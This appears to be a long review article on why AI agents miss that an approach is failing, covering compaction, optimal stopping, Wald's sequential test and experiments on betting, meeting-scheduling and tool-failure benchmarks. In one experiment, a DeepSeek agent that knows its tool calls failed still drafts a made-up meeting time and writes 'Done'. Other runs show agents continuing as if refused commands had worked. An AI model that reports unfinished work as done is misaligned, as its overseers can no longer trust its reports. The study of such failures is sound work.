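# When AI agents do not notice they are failing: evidence on adapting to feedback, detecting a losing approach, and stopping

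## How an AI agent uses feedback, and where the loop can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading each result before it acts again. It should use those results to decide what to do next, but sometimes it doesn't. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated season of football betting. In one run, the model Kimi K2.5 sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row, even though it wrote in its reasoning that the command "keeps returning empty".

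Agents now work for hours on a single task, often with nobody watching. How much of that time is useful depends on whether they can tell that an approach is failing and drop it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A user types a request. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. This text is called the context, and it is all the information the model receives at that step. The model may reply with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. If the model writes a message to the user without a tool call, the loop ends and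 control returns to the user. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to last.

Codex resends the history with every query because it does not rely on state stored on the server. An error from the third step can therefore influence the fortieth only if its text is still in the context or the agent wrote it to a file. The basic loop also has no separate component that checks whether the work is going well. The harness runs tools and appends their output, and the model has to judge progress while choosing its next action.

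A feedback signal is anything the environment returns that bears on whether the agent's approach works, such as an error message, a test result or a bank balance. Some signals are clear on their own. Others, like a balance that shrinks by one percent a day, mean little until the model compares them with earlier values, which it must be able to see.

### Compaction, and how a warning gets lost

Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can handle in one query, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The usual solution is compaction, in which a model summarises the history so far and the agent continues with the summary in place of the full history. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length, though in an early version the user had to request it.

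*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, describes compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, as "lossy by design" and warns that it can drop details whose importance shows only later. In a small test in the guide, an agent read eight long review documents on ageing research, roughly 330,000 tokens in all, and compaction reduced the history to a summary of about 2,800 tokens. The summary kept all three of the main facts that the test checked for, but none of the three small details, which were figures from appendix tables. Six facts from one run are limited evidence, but such large reductions are common. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction usually removes 90 to 99 percent of tokens, with no guarantee that the model keeps the same things from one run to the next.

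A summary can easily drop an early warning. Suppose a test fails once at step 12 with an odd message and then passes. The failure looks like noise when the summary is written at step 100, even though it would have explained the problem the agent is facing at step 200. The agent has no reason to look for the missing detail because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

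The harm from summarising an agent's history depends on whether the lost information is also stored elsewhere. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three, interrupted a successful run partway, had another model cut the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5 percent with the best of them. The test was harsh, because many of the histories were short enough to need no compaction and the agent got only as many further actions as the original run had used, which left little room to recover lost information. The difference between kinds of task is more informative. In web search, where the findings exist only in the context, success fell from 52.9 percent when the history was cut early to 34.6 percent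 when it was cut late. In coding, it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent, apparently because the edited files preserved much of the progress.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a milder form of the same pattern. They ran coding and research tasks that last for hours, with the work saved on disk. Two models with million-token windows scored about the same whether compaction came early or late, though with only two runs per task and setting, the study could have missed a small effect. Compaction did lose text that existed only in the context. One task came with three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing after the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth.

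These findings concern facts and rules, so applying them to warnings is an inference, though a small one. When an agent tries an approach, sees it fail and undoes its edits, the files return to their earlier state, and the only record of the failure is in the context. Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives among the things a summary must include because the agent cannot recover them from the environment.

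### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the action follows a plan regardless of the outcome. For example, a heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, however warm the room is. In closed-loop control, the action depends on the measured outcome. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the one you set, and switches the heater on or off according to the difference.

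In closed-loop monitoring, an agent compares results with its expectations during the run and changes or ends its approach accordingly. A thermostat works similarly, comparing the measured temperature with its setting and turning the heater on or off. Every result is added to the agent's context before its next action, but if the model does not compare the result with what it expected, the agent behaves like a heater on a timer, which runs on schedule whatever the temperature.

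A simple thermostat also cannot detect a broken boiler. The room stays cold, and the thermostat keeps calling for heat as long as it has power. Its response to each reading is correct. To find the fault, something would have to detect that the temperature had not risen after an hour of calling for heat. Something would then have to shut the system down and call for a repair.

### Updating, detection and stopping

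The broken boiler example illustrates three separate functions that people tend to treat as one when they say an agent "didn't learn from its mistakes". Updating is changing beliefs or actions in response to feedback. Detection is recognising that the current approach is losing or making no progress. Stopping is ending the approach or the run, or handing it to a person, when continuing is not worthwhile.

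Each can fail while the others work. For example, an agent might have to repair a program that fails twelve date-handling tests.

Suppose an error message names the file that contains the fault, but the agent keeps editing a different one. After the fourth identical error, it reports that it is making no progress and hands the task back. The agent detected the lack of progress and stopped, but it failed at updating because it never used the content of the message.

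Now suppose the agent responds sensibly to each new error. It adds a missing import, then converts a data type in response to the next error, and continues this way for sixty edits. Twelve tests failed at the start and twelve still fail. This is a failure of detection, because the agent would obey its instruction to give up after an hour without progress, but it has never compared the two counts.

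In the last version, the agent fails only at stopping. It adjusts to each error and correctly writes that an hour with this date library has produced nothing. But after each attempt it decides that one more variant would take little effort, and it continues through the night on a repair worth ten minutes of a programmer's time.

In real runs, these failures rarely occur separately, and one can hide another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command the system refuses for lack of permission. The agent carries on as if the command had worked and issues further commands that depend on it. This begins as a failure to update, but an agent that misunderstands its situation has little chance of detecting that it has stopped making progress. The distinction is still useful for choosing remedies. A clearer error message may help an agent update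 without helping it stop, whereas a budget cap, a fixed limit on money, time or tool calls, ends a run even if no one has detected a problem.

### Lack of skill, and the knowledge-action gap

These failures are different from being unable to do the task. An agent that cannot write a working date parser will fail however well it reads its results. But if it is good at detecting failure and stopping, it will make only a few attempts and then report that it failed. A low benchmark score could reflect either problem. Better evidence comes from watching what the agent does after it gets negative feedback, or from checking whether the same model succeeds once someone points that feedback out.

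The length of a run can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. In their example, finding and buying a pair of headphones online takes eight. By their account, an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part is failing repeatedly at a short task, not taking on a long one. Spending 50 actions on a task that needs eight would be a good warning sign, if the agent had any estimate of how many the task needs.

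A different shortfall is the knowledge-action gap, in which the agent states the right diagnosis or plan and then does not act on it. Grady and colleagues use the term for a pattern they saw across many betting runs. "Knowledge" here means only that the right sentence appears in the model's output, however much or little that sentence affects the next tool call. The gap can occur in any of the three functions, since an agent can write down the correct fix, the correct verdict on its approach or the correct decision to quit, and then not follow it. The run with the 50 commands shows both a lack of skill and this gap. As the context grew long, the model lost the ability to format a command properly. It also wrote that it would try again properly, and then sent the identical text.

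### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An agent that stops too late wastes time and money on an approach that has already failed, and it may also do damage if it has access to real accounts or files. An agent can also stop too early, by abandoning an approach that would have worked or by declaring the task finished while it is unfinished or still running. Declaring the task finished too soon is called premature completion, and the loop makes it easy because any message without a tool call ends the run.

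Correcting an agent's tendency to stop too early tends to make it continue when it should stop, and vice versa. One benchmark used by Salle and colleagues asks agents to reproduce the results of a research paper. Because agents "tend to stop early" on it, Salle and colleagues followed the benchmark's designers and had the harness reply to every message that lacked a tool call. The reply told the agent to take the next step and said it had plenty of time left. This is a sensible way to address premature completion, but an agent that had stopped for a good reason would have received the same reply.

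Compaction appears to contribute both to stopping too early and to running out of actions. In the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical, which uses up their budget. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled appeared in 56.7 percent of the failures that ended early, against 46.0 percent of those that ran out of actions. These are associations among failed runs, and the second difference is not large, but they suggest that a faulty summary can lead an agent to either error, depending on what is wrong with it.

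### Long runs and absent people

These failures do more harm in longer runs. Wang and colleagues observe that even a small error rate per step compounds when each step depends on the ones before. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and any uncorrected error ruins the task, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 percent, the success rate is about 90 percent for 10 steps, 37 percent for 100 and less than 1 percent for 500. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.1 percent, and a 500-step run succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Runs of 500 steps are realistic, though, since the betting agents made between 500 and 1,000 tool calls per season.

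Long runs also go through more compactions, and each one can lose the record of what has already failed. At the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tried, the two GPT models they tested on all three benchmarks averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run. An undetected mistake near the start can also waste more work in a long run.

In interactive use, the user catches many of the failures an agent misses. In Bolin's example, the agent adds a diagram to a document and reports that it has done so, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The user has compared the result with what they wanted, which is the step missing from the agent's own feedback loop. Anyone watching the screen would also have interrupted the agent long before it ran the broken command for the fiftieth time. Without a person watching, detecting failure and stopping are left to the model or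 to whatever crude rules the harness contains, such as a loop breaker that halts an agent when it repeats itself. A person who returns the next morning may have only the agent's final message to judge by, and that message was written by the same model that missed the failure.

The evidence on how agents handle these functions starts with theory about how many bad results it should take before a person or a machine concludes that an approach is losing. Next come controlled experiments, which can isolate a single function but use short, artificial tasks. Long simulations of betting and shopkeeping are closer to real work, but they make it harder to tell which function failed. Records of agent runs follow, and then incident reports and surveys from ordinary use, where failures have real consequences but their causes are often unclear. Trials of remedies come last.

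## How much evidence shows that an approach is losing

An agent that has lost ten bets in a row may have a bad strategy or bad luck. Statisticians have worked on telling the two apart since the 1940s, and their results show roughly when a competent monitor with the same feedback would have given up. Carrying on is reasonable until that point, even if the approach later turns out to be hopeless, and a mistake after it.

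### The stopping rule

An agent should continue only while the expected gain from continuing is worth more than the further money, time and tool calls it would use. What it has already spent is gone whatever it does next, so that spending should not affect the decision. Economists call such past spending sunk costs.

*Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, from a UCLA text on optimal stopping, gives the example of a house sale in which the seller pays a fixed cost c for each offer and must accept it or lose it. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policy is to accept the first one that reaches 1 − √(2c), which is 0.8 when an offer costs 0.02. This threshold stays the same however many offers the seller has already paid for, so a seller who has had 49 low offers should not lower it to cut their losses or raise it to win the money back.

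The seller knows the odds of a good offer from the start, so a run of low offers adds no information. An agent seldom knows its odds of success, so it can learn about them from past results. Forty-nine failed repairs are evidence that the fiftieth will fail too, which is a good reason to stop. The hours spent on those repairs are not a reason to stop. Experiments covered later test whether language models distinguish the evidence from past attempts from the time spent on them.

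The best time to stop still depends heavily on the penalty for each further step. Suppose a running total goes up or down by 1 with equal chance at each step, and someone's reward is the highest total reached, minus a fixed penalty per step. An exercise in the same chapter shows that they should give up once the total falls 12 below its highest value if the penalty is 0.04, or 6 below if it is 0.08.

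The simplest way to apply the rule is to compare stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. This comparison is right whenever it favours continuing, but it can also make an agent stop too early. *Chapter 5. Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, from the same text, gives an example in which the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one step, and 2 for stopping after two. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops now and misses the larger reward. Programmers often face rewards like these, because a large repair can break more tests before it fixes any.

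### Wald's test

To estimate the gain from continuing, an agent needs some idea of how likely its approach is to work. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a method for updating that judgment after each result. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* describes the procedure.

The sequential probability ratio test starts with two hypotheses, such as "this strategy wins 52.5 percent of its bets" and "it wins 47.5 percent". After each bet, the monitor divides the probability of the result under the losing hypothesis by its probability under the winning one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. A lost bet raises the total and a won bet lowers it. The test accepts the losing hypothesis if the total reaches an upper threshold, and the winning hypothesis if it reaches a lower one. Until then, the test continues with the next bet.

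The thresholds depend on the error rates the user will accept. Let α be the chance of judging a sound strategy to be losing, and β the chance of judging a losing one to be sound. The upper threshold is approximately log((1 − β)/α) and the lower one log(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5 percent, these are plus and minus 2.944, the natural logarithm of 19. At the upper threshold, the results so far are 19 times as probable if the strategy is losing as if it is sound.

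If the strategy is losing, the total ends near +2.944 in 95 percent of cases and near −2.944 in the other 5 percent, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the average amount that one result adds gives roughly how many results the test needs on average.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. If that test needs an average of 500 results to separate two hypotheses, a cleverer agent cannot reliably do it in 100 with the same results and error rates.

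The error rates need not be 5 percent. The UCLA text derives Wald's test from the costs of making each further observation, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. An agent spending hundreds of pounds an hour should therefore settle for weaker evidence than one betting pennies.

### Two worked examples

The figures in these examples are original arithmetic from the formulas above, not results from a study.

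An agent places even-money bets and expects to gain 5p for every pound staked, but on average it loses 5p. This is about what a bettor with no insight would lose to the bookmakers' margin of 5.3 percent in the simulation by Grady and colleagues. The agent believes its win rate is 0.525, but the true rate is 0.475. Each loss adds 0.1001 to the total and each win subtracts the same amount. Because losses are only slightly more common than wins, the average bet adds 0.0050. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0050 gives about 530 bets.

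The betting agents averaged between 115 and 360 bets per run, depending on the model, so most would finish the season before the test gave a result. After 200 bets, an agent with this losing strategy would still be level or ahead about a quarter of the time.

The second example uses a forecaster who gives home teams a 40 percent chance of winning when they actually win 30 percent of the time. Both percentages come from a self-critique that one of the betting agents wrote. A home win subtracts 0.288 from the total, and any other result adds 0.154. The total rises by an average of 0.0216 per match, so the test needs about 123 matches. It could therefore finish about a third of the way through a Premier League season, which has 380 matches.

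The table adds two further cases, again with both error rates at 5 percent.

| What the monitor counts | Believed rate | True rate | Average number of results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on even-money bets | 52.5% | 47.5% | 530 |
| Wins on bets at 4 to 1 (edge of +5% believed, −5% true) | 21% | 19% | 2,150 |
| Home wins | 40% | 30% | 123 |
| Wins by outsiders | 40% | 12.5% | 14 |

Profit and loss can therefore be too noisy to show within a season that a strategy is failing, while calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, can show it sooner. Most of the difference between 530 and 123 comes from the size of the error. The bettor's win rate was off by 5 percentage points and the forecaster's by 10, and the evidence in each result grows roughly with the square of the error. If the forecaster had been off by only 5 points, detecting the error would have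 taken about 500 matches.

Checking calibration does have other advantages. Every match tests a forecast, including matches the agent does not bet on, and a few large stakes cannot distort the result. It also tests whether the agent's edges are as large as its model predicts. If the model predicts large edges, the agent should be making large profits, so breaking even is evidence against the model. An agent that checks only whether it is up or down will miss this.

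Whether an agent is wrong to persist depends on the evidence available to it. An agent that keeps betting after 150 disappointing results may be acting reasonably if it can see only its balance. Continuing is much harder to justify if it also has 150 forecasts showing that its probabilities are badly wrong.

These numbers are approximate in real use. The true edge may lie between the two hypotheses. If the edge is zero, the test takes about 900 bets on average and is equally likely to favor either hypothesis. The formula for the average also assumes that results are independent, but an agent's attempts often aren't. If ten versions of a repair all rest on the same wrong assumption, their failures provide closer to one failure's worth of evidence than ten.

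An agent that doubts its strategy from the start needs less evidence to conclude that it is losing. If the agent initially considers the strategy equally likely to be sound or losing, losses must exceed wins by 30 before the probability that it is losing reaches 95 percent. If the agent initially gives the strategy a one in five chance of being sound, an excess of 16 is enough. Even one in five seems too high for a newcomer betting against professional bookmakers.

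### Detecting a change during the run

Wald's test assumes that the approach was either sound or losing from the start. In a non-stationary environment, one whose rules or probabilities change during the run, a good approach can stop working partway through. A simple running total is slow to detect this because later failures must first offset the early successes.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids the problem by never letting the total fall below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write it as W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ_n), where ℓ_n is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest result. CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In their example, the average of a noisy signal moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it happened. A threshold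 of 1 would have been faster, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it delays detection. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to it. Suppose the even-money bettor's edge falls from +5 to −5 percent partway through a run. With the alarm set at 30 net losses, detection takes up to about 420 further bets on average, and false alarms come about once in 3,400 bets. Doubling the threshold to 60 raises the delay to about 1,010 bets but cuts false alarms to fewer than one in 80,000. Either delay is longer than a season of betting, so an agent that watched only its wins and losses would probably miss the change.

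### Signals that need no statistics

Much of the feedback agents get is far clearer than a lost bet, like the empty result that Kimi K2.5 kept getting from its broken command. If the command had been sound but the system unreliable, so that each attempt had an even chance of working, it would have taken five failures in a row to cross the 2.944 threshold. With a one-in-ten chance per attempt, it would have taken 28. An agent can simply count identical results instead of calculating this.

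*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) applies a count of this kind to agents that search for information. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless results but mostly kept searching. The paper's remedy is a rule, enforced from outside the model, that counts how many results in a row the agent has judged useless and acts on that count. Benchmark scores can hide the failure to stop, because when calls are free and the deadline is known, an agent that searches until the deadline succeeds just as often as one that stops earlier, though it uses every available call.

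### Late and misleading feedback

Betting is relatively easy to monitor because the simulation settles every bet and reports the new balance after each matchday. If an agent instead learns each outcome 100 actions late, it will take 100 more actions before the test can show that its approach is losing. Many tasks give a real result only at the end, so until then the agent has to rely on intermediate signals such as its own tests.

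Those signals may carry little information. *E-valuator* (2025) judges whether an agent's run will end in a correct answer by applying a sequential test to scores that a separate verifier gives the agent's work as it proceeds. The paper notes that no test based on those scores can do better than guessing if successful and failed runs produce the same pattern of scores.

Likewise, the absence of an error message is evidence of success only where a failure would probably have produced one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe agents that stop before the task is done, raise no error and give a fluent answer.

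Feedback can also mislead. One agent in the study by Grady and colleagues tested its betting strategy on past seasons and got a return of 9,858 percent, because data it should have kept for testing had leaked into the model's training. The run later made a profit, which Grady and colleagues attribute to cautious stakes, so even the final balance did not reveal the leak. Another agent won a large bet early, then kept the same strategy from the second matchday to the end of the season and lost almost two thirds of its money. A single win is very weak evidence. At even money, it moves Wald's total by 0.1, and a verdict requires 2.944.

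### The cost of quitting too soon

A monitor that quits after the first run of poor results will catch losing strategies early, but it will also abandon many good ones. For example, a bettor with a 5 percent edge on even-money bets who quits after reaching 10 more losses than wins has a 37 percent chance of eventually abandoning the strategy. If the threshold is 30, the chance falls to 5 percent.

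Long losing streaks are also more common than people expect. A strategy that backs outcomes with a 30 percent chance will more often than not lose ten in a row at some point in 115 bets, however good the odds it gets. The most profitable GPT-5.4 run in the betting study lost ten bets in a row and still finished 34 percent up. A Kimi K2.5 run was 70 percent up with a working model, but it abandoned the model in mid-December and ended the season with £25 of its original £220. Corrupted tool calls also contributed to that loss.

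An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by making it cheaper to continue. In another run, GPT-5.4 compared its model with the bookmakers' odds using log loss, which penalises confident wrong forecasts, and found its model slightly worse (0.974 against 0.971). It then cut its stakes to a penny on most matchdays. This gave up any chance of a large profit, but each match still tested its forecasts as well as it would have with larger stakes.

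## Experiments in which a working tool stops working

When a tool fails every time, a few failures are enough for an agent to conclude that it should try something else. To create this situation, researchers can give an agent several ways to do the same job, break one of them, and watch what the agent does next. They know when the break happened, and because another way still works, they can rule out an impossible task as the reason for continued failure.

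### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have tested people on a similar problem since the 1940s. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sees four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and has to match each new card to one of them. The tester doesn't say which feature counts, only whether each match is right or wrong. After several correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, so someone who has been matching by colour starts hearing "wrong" and has to work out that shape now counts.

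Psychologists call this change from one rule to another set-shifting. Continuing to match by the old rule after feedback has shown that it is wrong is a perseverative error, while finding the right rule and then drifting away from it is a failure to maintain set.

Recent language models do well with the cards. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five correct matches in a row completed a rule, and the score for that rule was five divided by the number of guesses it took. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier guesses, as the models always could. The best models matched or beat people when the cards came as text. Some weaker models struggled with pictures of the cards, and they made most of their errors after they had found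 the right rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), which tested slightly older models, every model except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did.

Models can also recover quickly in reversal learning, a related task in which the correct responses swap without notice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes sessions in which both models' and people's accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after the swap, then recovered after that single error. However, the paper selected these sessions because accuracy was above chance on the trial after the error, so they show that models can recover this fast but not how often they do.

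In these tests the model only has to work out the rule, whereas an agent is trying to finish a job when it gets evidence that a tool has stopped working.

### A card-sorting test with tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaced the cards with tools. In the main experiment, the agent arranges meetings. On each turn a simulated user asks for a meeting, and the agent has to gather background such as the participants' preferences, find a free slot and draft a message without sending it. The agent has fifteen tools for finding a slot, in three groups of five (A, B and C) that differ only in their names and descriptions. At any time one group works, and the tools in the other two return only a failure notice.

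Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B replaces it. After turn 40, Ye splits the run into three copies. A works again in one copy, C works for the first time in another, and B keeps working in the third, the no-shift control. After turn 65, Ye splits each of the two copies that changed into three in the same way, and the runs end at turn 90. The copies in each split start from the same saved session, so any later difference between them comes from the change of tools or from chance in the model's output.

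Ye did this 16 times for each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. No run was long enough to trigger compaction, so every earlier success and failure was still in the context.

Ye's main measures are these:

- Target share is the fraction of slot-finding calls that go to the working group between one change and the next.
- Set-shifting accuracy is the product of the target shares after each change so far, Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.
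- Task completion is the fraction of turns in which the agent calls at least one working slot-finding tool, uses the background tools it needs and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the message.

Accuracy and completion can differ widely. An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn completes every task, but its target share is 0.5 and its accuracy after three changes is 0.125. Accuracy falls as changes accumulate, even if the agent behaves the same way throughout.

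### What the agents did

The table gives the results for turns 41 to 65.

| Model | Completion: B keeps working (control) | Completion: A works again | Completion: C works for the first time | Target share: control | Target share: A | Target share: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
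| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.5 completed 87 percent of its turns after the change to C, a group that had never worked before. It did this by calling several groups at once, and on about half of these turns it called all three. Its target share was only 0.25, but this does not necessarily mean it adapted poorly, because the share was only 0.52 in the control, where nothing had changed. GPT-5.5 was already spreading its calls before the tools changed, which helped it reach the working group afterwards. The extra calls have no penalty in a simulation but would take time and money in real use.

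Spreading calls did not always work. In the copies where A came back for 25 turns before C took over, GPT-5.5 completed 69 percent of its turns, compared with 100 percent in the matching control.

DeepSeek tended to pick one group and stay with it. By turn 40 it had settled on B in 12 of its 16 runs, meaning that at least 80 percent of its recent slot-finding calls went to B. Every time it missed C in those runs, it had gone back to B, the classic perseverative error. Gemini settled on B in 10 of 16 runs, and in those runs it went back to B in 93 percent of the cases where it missed C.

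MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs and often called A and B together, so it mostly had no habit of using B to break. Its target share was 0.82 when A came back, but its share on B in the control was only 0.40. The high share after A came back is therefore more likely to reflect an existing preference for A than adaptation to the change.

More time helped very little. In the copies where C took over after turn 40 and kept working to the end, the share of turns completed rose between the last two blocks of 25 turns from 66 to 68 percent for DeepSeek, from 60 to 68 percent for MiMo, and from 39 to 49 percent for Gemini. These agents had 50 turns to encounter failures, when a handful should have been enough.

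### Two runs up close

In one DeepSeek run, the agent was still calling group A at turn 41, although A had stopped working 25 turns earlier. The user wanted a meeting on a Tuesday morning. The agent tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", drafted a message proposing 1:30 in the afternoon, a time it had seen in the output of a time-zone tool, and then wrote "Done". It did much the same for the next 24 turns, with only the names and dates changing. The agent noticed that its calls failed, but it had found a way to produce a message without them, so the failures never stopped it from finishing, and it never tried another group.

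A MiMo run went wrong earlier in the process. The agent updated on the feedback, but it read the broken tool's failure notices as answers about the calendar and concluded that nobody was free that morning. At turn 41 it made eight slot-finding calls instead of its usual three, all to A and B, and then drafted a message about the lack of availability.

That mistake is partly due to the test, because a bare failure notice is ambiguous. Ye therefore repeated one sequence of changes with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 (0.06 with the original notice, 0.05 with the clearer message) or DeepSeek (about 0.35 with both). This is evidence that vague feedback was not the main cause for those two models, though each had only four or five runs with the clearer message. Ye did not repeat the test with MiMo, the model that seems most likely to benefit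 from a clearer message.

The patterns also held in a different harness, with four runs each for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo. Ye also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in six runs. When C took over, Opus behaved like GPT-5.5, completing 99 percent of its turns, mostly by calling several groups. When A came back, Opus sent 97 percent of its calls to A.

### Ability and default behaviour

How many groups an agent calls depends heavily on how the tools are described. Ye built two more sets of tools, one for diagnosing faults in online services and one for cloud storage, and wrote two descriptions of each. One presented the groups as parts of a single service and the other as rival providers. With cloud storage, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn under the single-service description and an average of 1.15 under the rival description. Agents called fewer groups under the rival description in 53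 of 64 matched pairs.

Calling fewer groups helped only when the agent chose one that worked. DeepSeek's accuracy on fault diagnosis rose from 0.02 to 0.26. Gemini narrowed its cloud storage calls from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but its accuracy stayed close to zero because it chose a broken group. The low scores under the single-service description are also a little unfair to the agents, because that description said they needed every group to see the whole picture.

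Ye then returned to the meetings and added a short policy to the agent's instructions. Under this policy, the agent was to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently, switch to a different group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. The figures below come from 8 runs per model with the policy and 16 without it.

| Model | Accuracy without policy | Accuracy with policy | Turns that missed C when it was the working group, without policy | Same, with policy |
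|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 adapted better, but by less than the jump in its accuracy suggests. Its accuracy had been low mainly because it mixed groups, which the policy forbids. After turn 40 in the control, it missed the working group on only 2 percent of turns but still scored 0.28. The fall in its missed turns from 18 percent to zero is better evidence of adaptation, and DeepSeek's fall was larger. In one DeepSeek run with the policy, the agent tried B at turn 41, then A, then C, which worked, and it used only C after that.

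So these two models could switch groups, but by default they often did not. Their failure looks more like a bad habit than a missing skill, and a few sentences were enough to change it. But with the policy, the agent no longer had to work out the hardest part, which was how to act when one failure always means that the whole group is down. Where good tools sometimes fail by chance, switching at the first failure would be a mistake. Ye proposes tools with random reliability as a next step.

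The results for MiMo and Gemini are harder to interpret. These models may be unable to follow such a policy across a long session, or they may need different wording. Ye notes that the two models that responded also score higher on a general capability index, but the comparison covers only four models, which differ in many ways, so it cannot establish that capability is the reason.

The whole experiment warrants some caution because it is a single-author preprint that tested few models on simulated tools, with almost entirely yes-or-no feedback. Every tool in a group also fails at the same moment, which is simpler than most real outages. The experiment's best feature is its comparison with matched controls, and the differences between models on a never-used group of tools are large enough to take seriously.

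### Finding a backup among thousands of functions

In an earlier experiment, *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) told agents explicitly when a tool was unavailable. They wrote 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. The functions have meaningless names, such as function_987, so the agent has to search their descriptions to find the right ones. Every question has at least two solutions. For example, to list the staff who report to a certain manager, the agent can call a single function that returns the list, or look up the manager's ID with one function and pass it to another. When the agent first calls a function that belongs to a solution, the system disables that function and returns a message saying that it is unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

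The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The last column is our own calculation, not a result from the study.

| Model | Correct, no failure | Correct, first function disabled | Relative drop | First column squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% | 41% |
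| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% | 41% |

Wang, Hager and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to use feedback and form backup plans. The drops in success are large, but their size suggests that much of the decline comes from the difficulty of finding another solution, and agents did not necessarily ignore the message. An agent that loses its first solution has to find a second, so it must succeed twice at something it often fails to do once. If the two searches were equally hard and independent, its success rate would be roughly the square of the original. The actual results are fairly close to that, except that Gemini did clearly worse. The squared rate is only a rough estimate, because an agent may learn something useful from the first search.

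The study's error analysis supports this. In 53 to 66 percent of failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers removed the search and put only the three relevant functions in the context, disabling one made little difference to Qwen's performance. With 81 functions in the context, Qwen's accuracy after a failure fell below 40 percent. Most of these failures seem to come from a lack of skill at finding tools. In the meeting experiment, by contrast, DeepSeek had only three groups to choose from and could see them all.

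To test whether agents would stop, the study also gave them only irrelevant functions, which made the questions impossible to answer. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly often, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept going until it ran out of turns. Larger models scored higher but were no more resilient to a disabled function. The main results do not include reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

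### Tests of newer models and other failures

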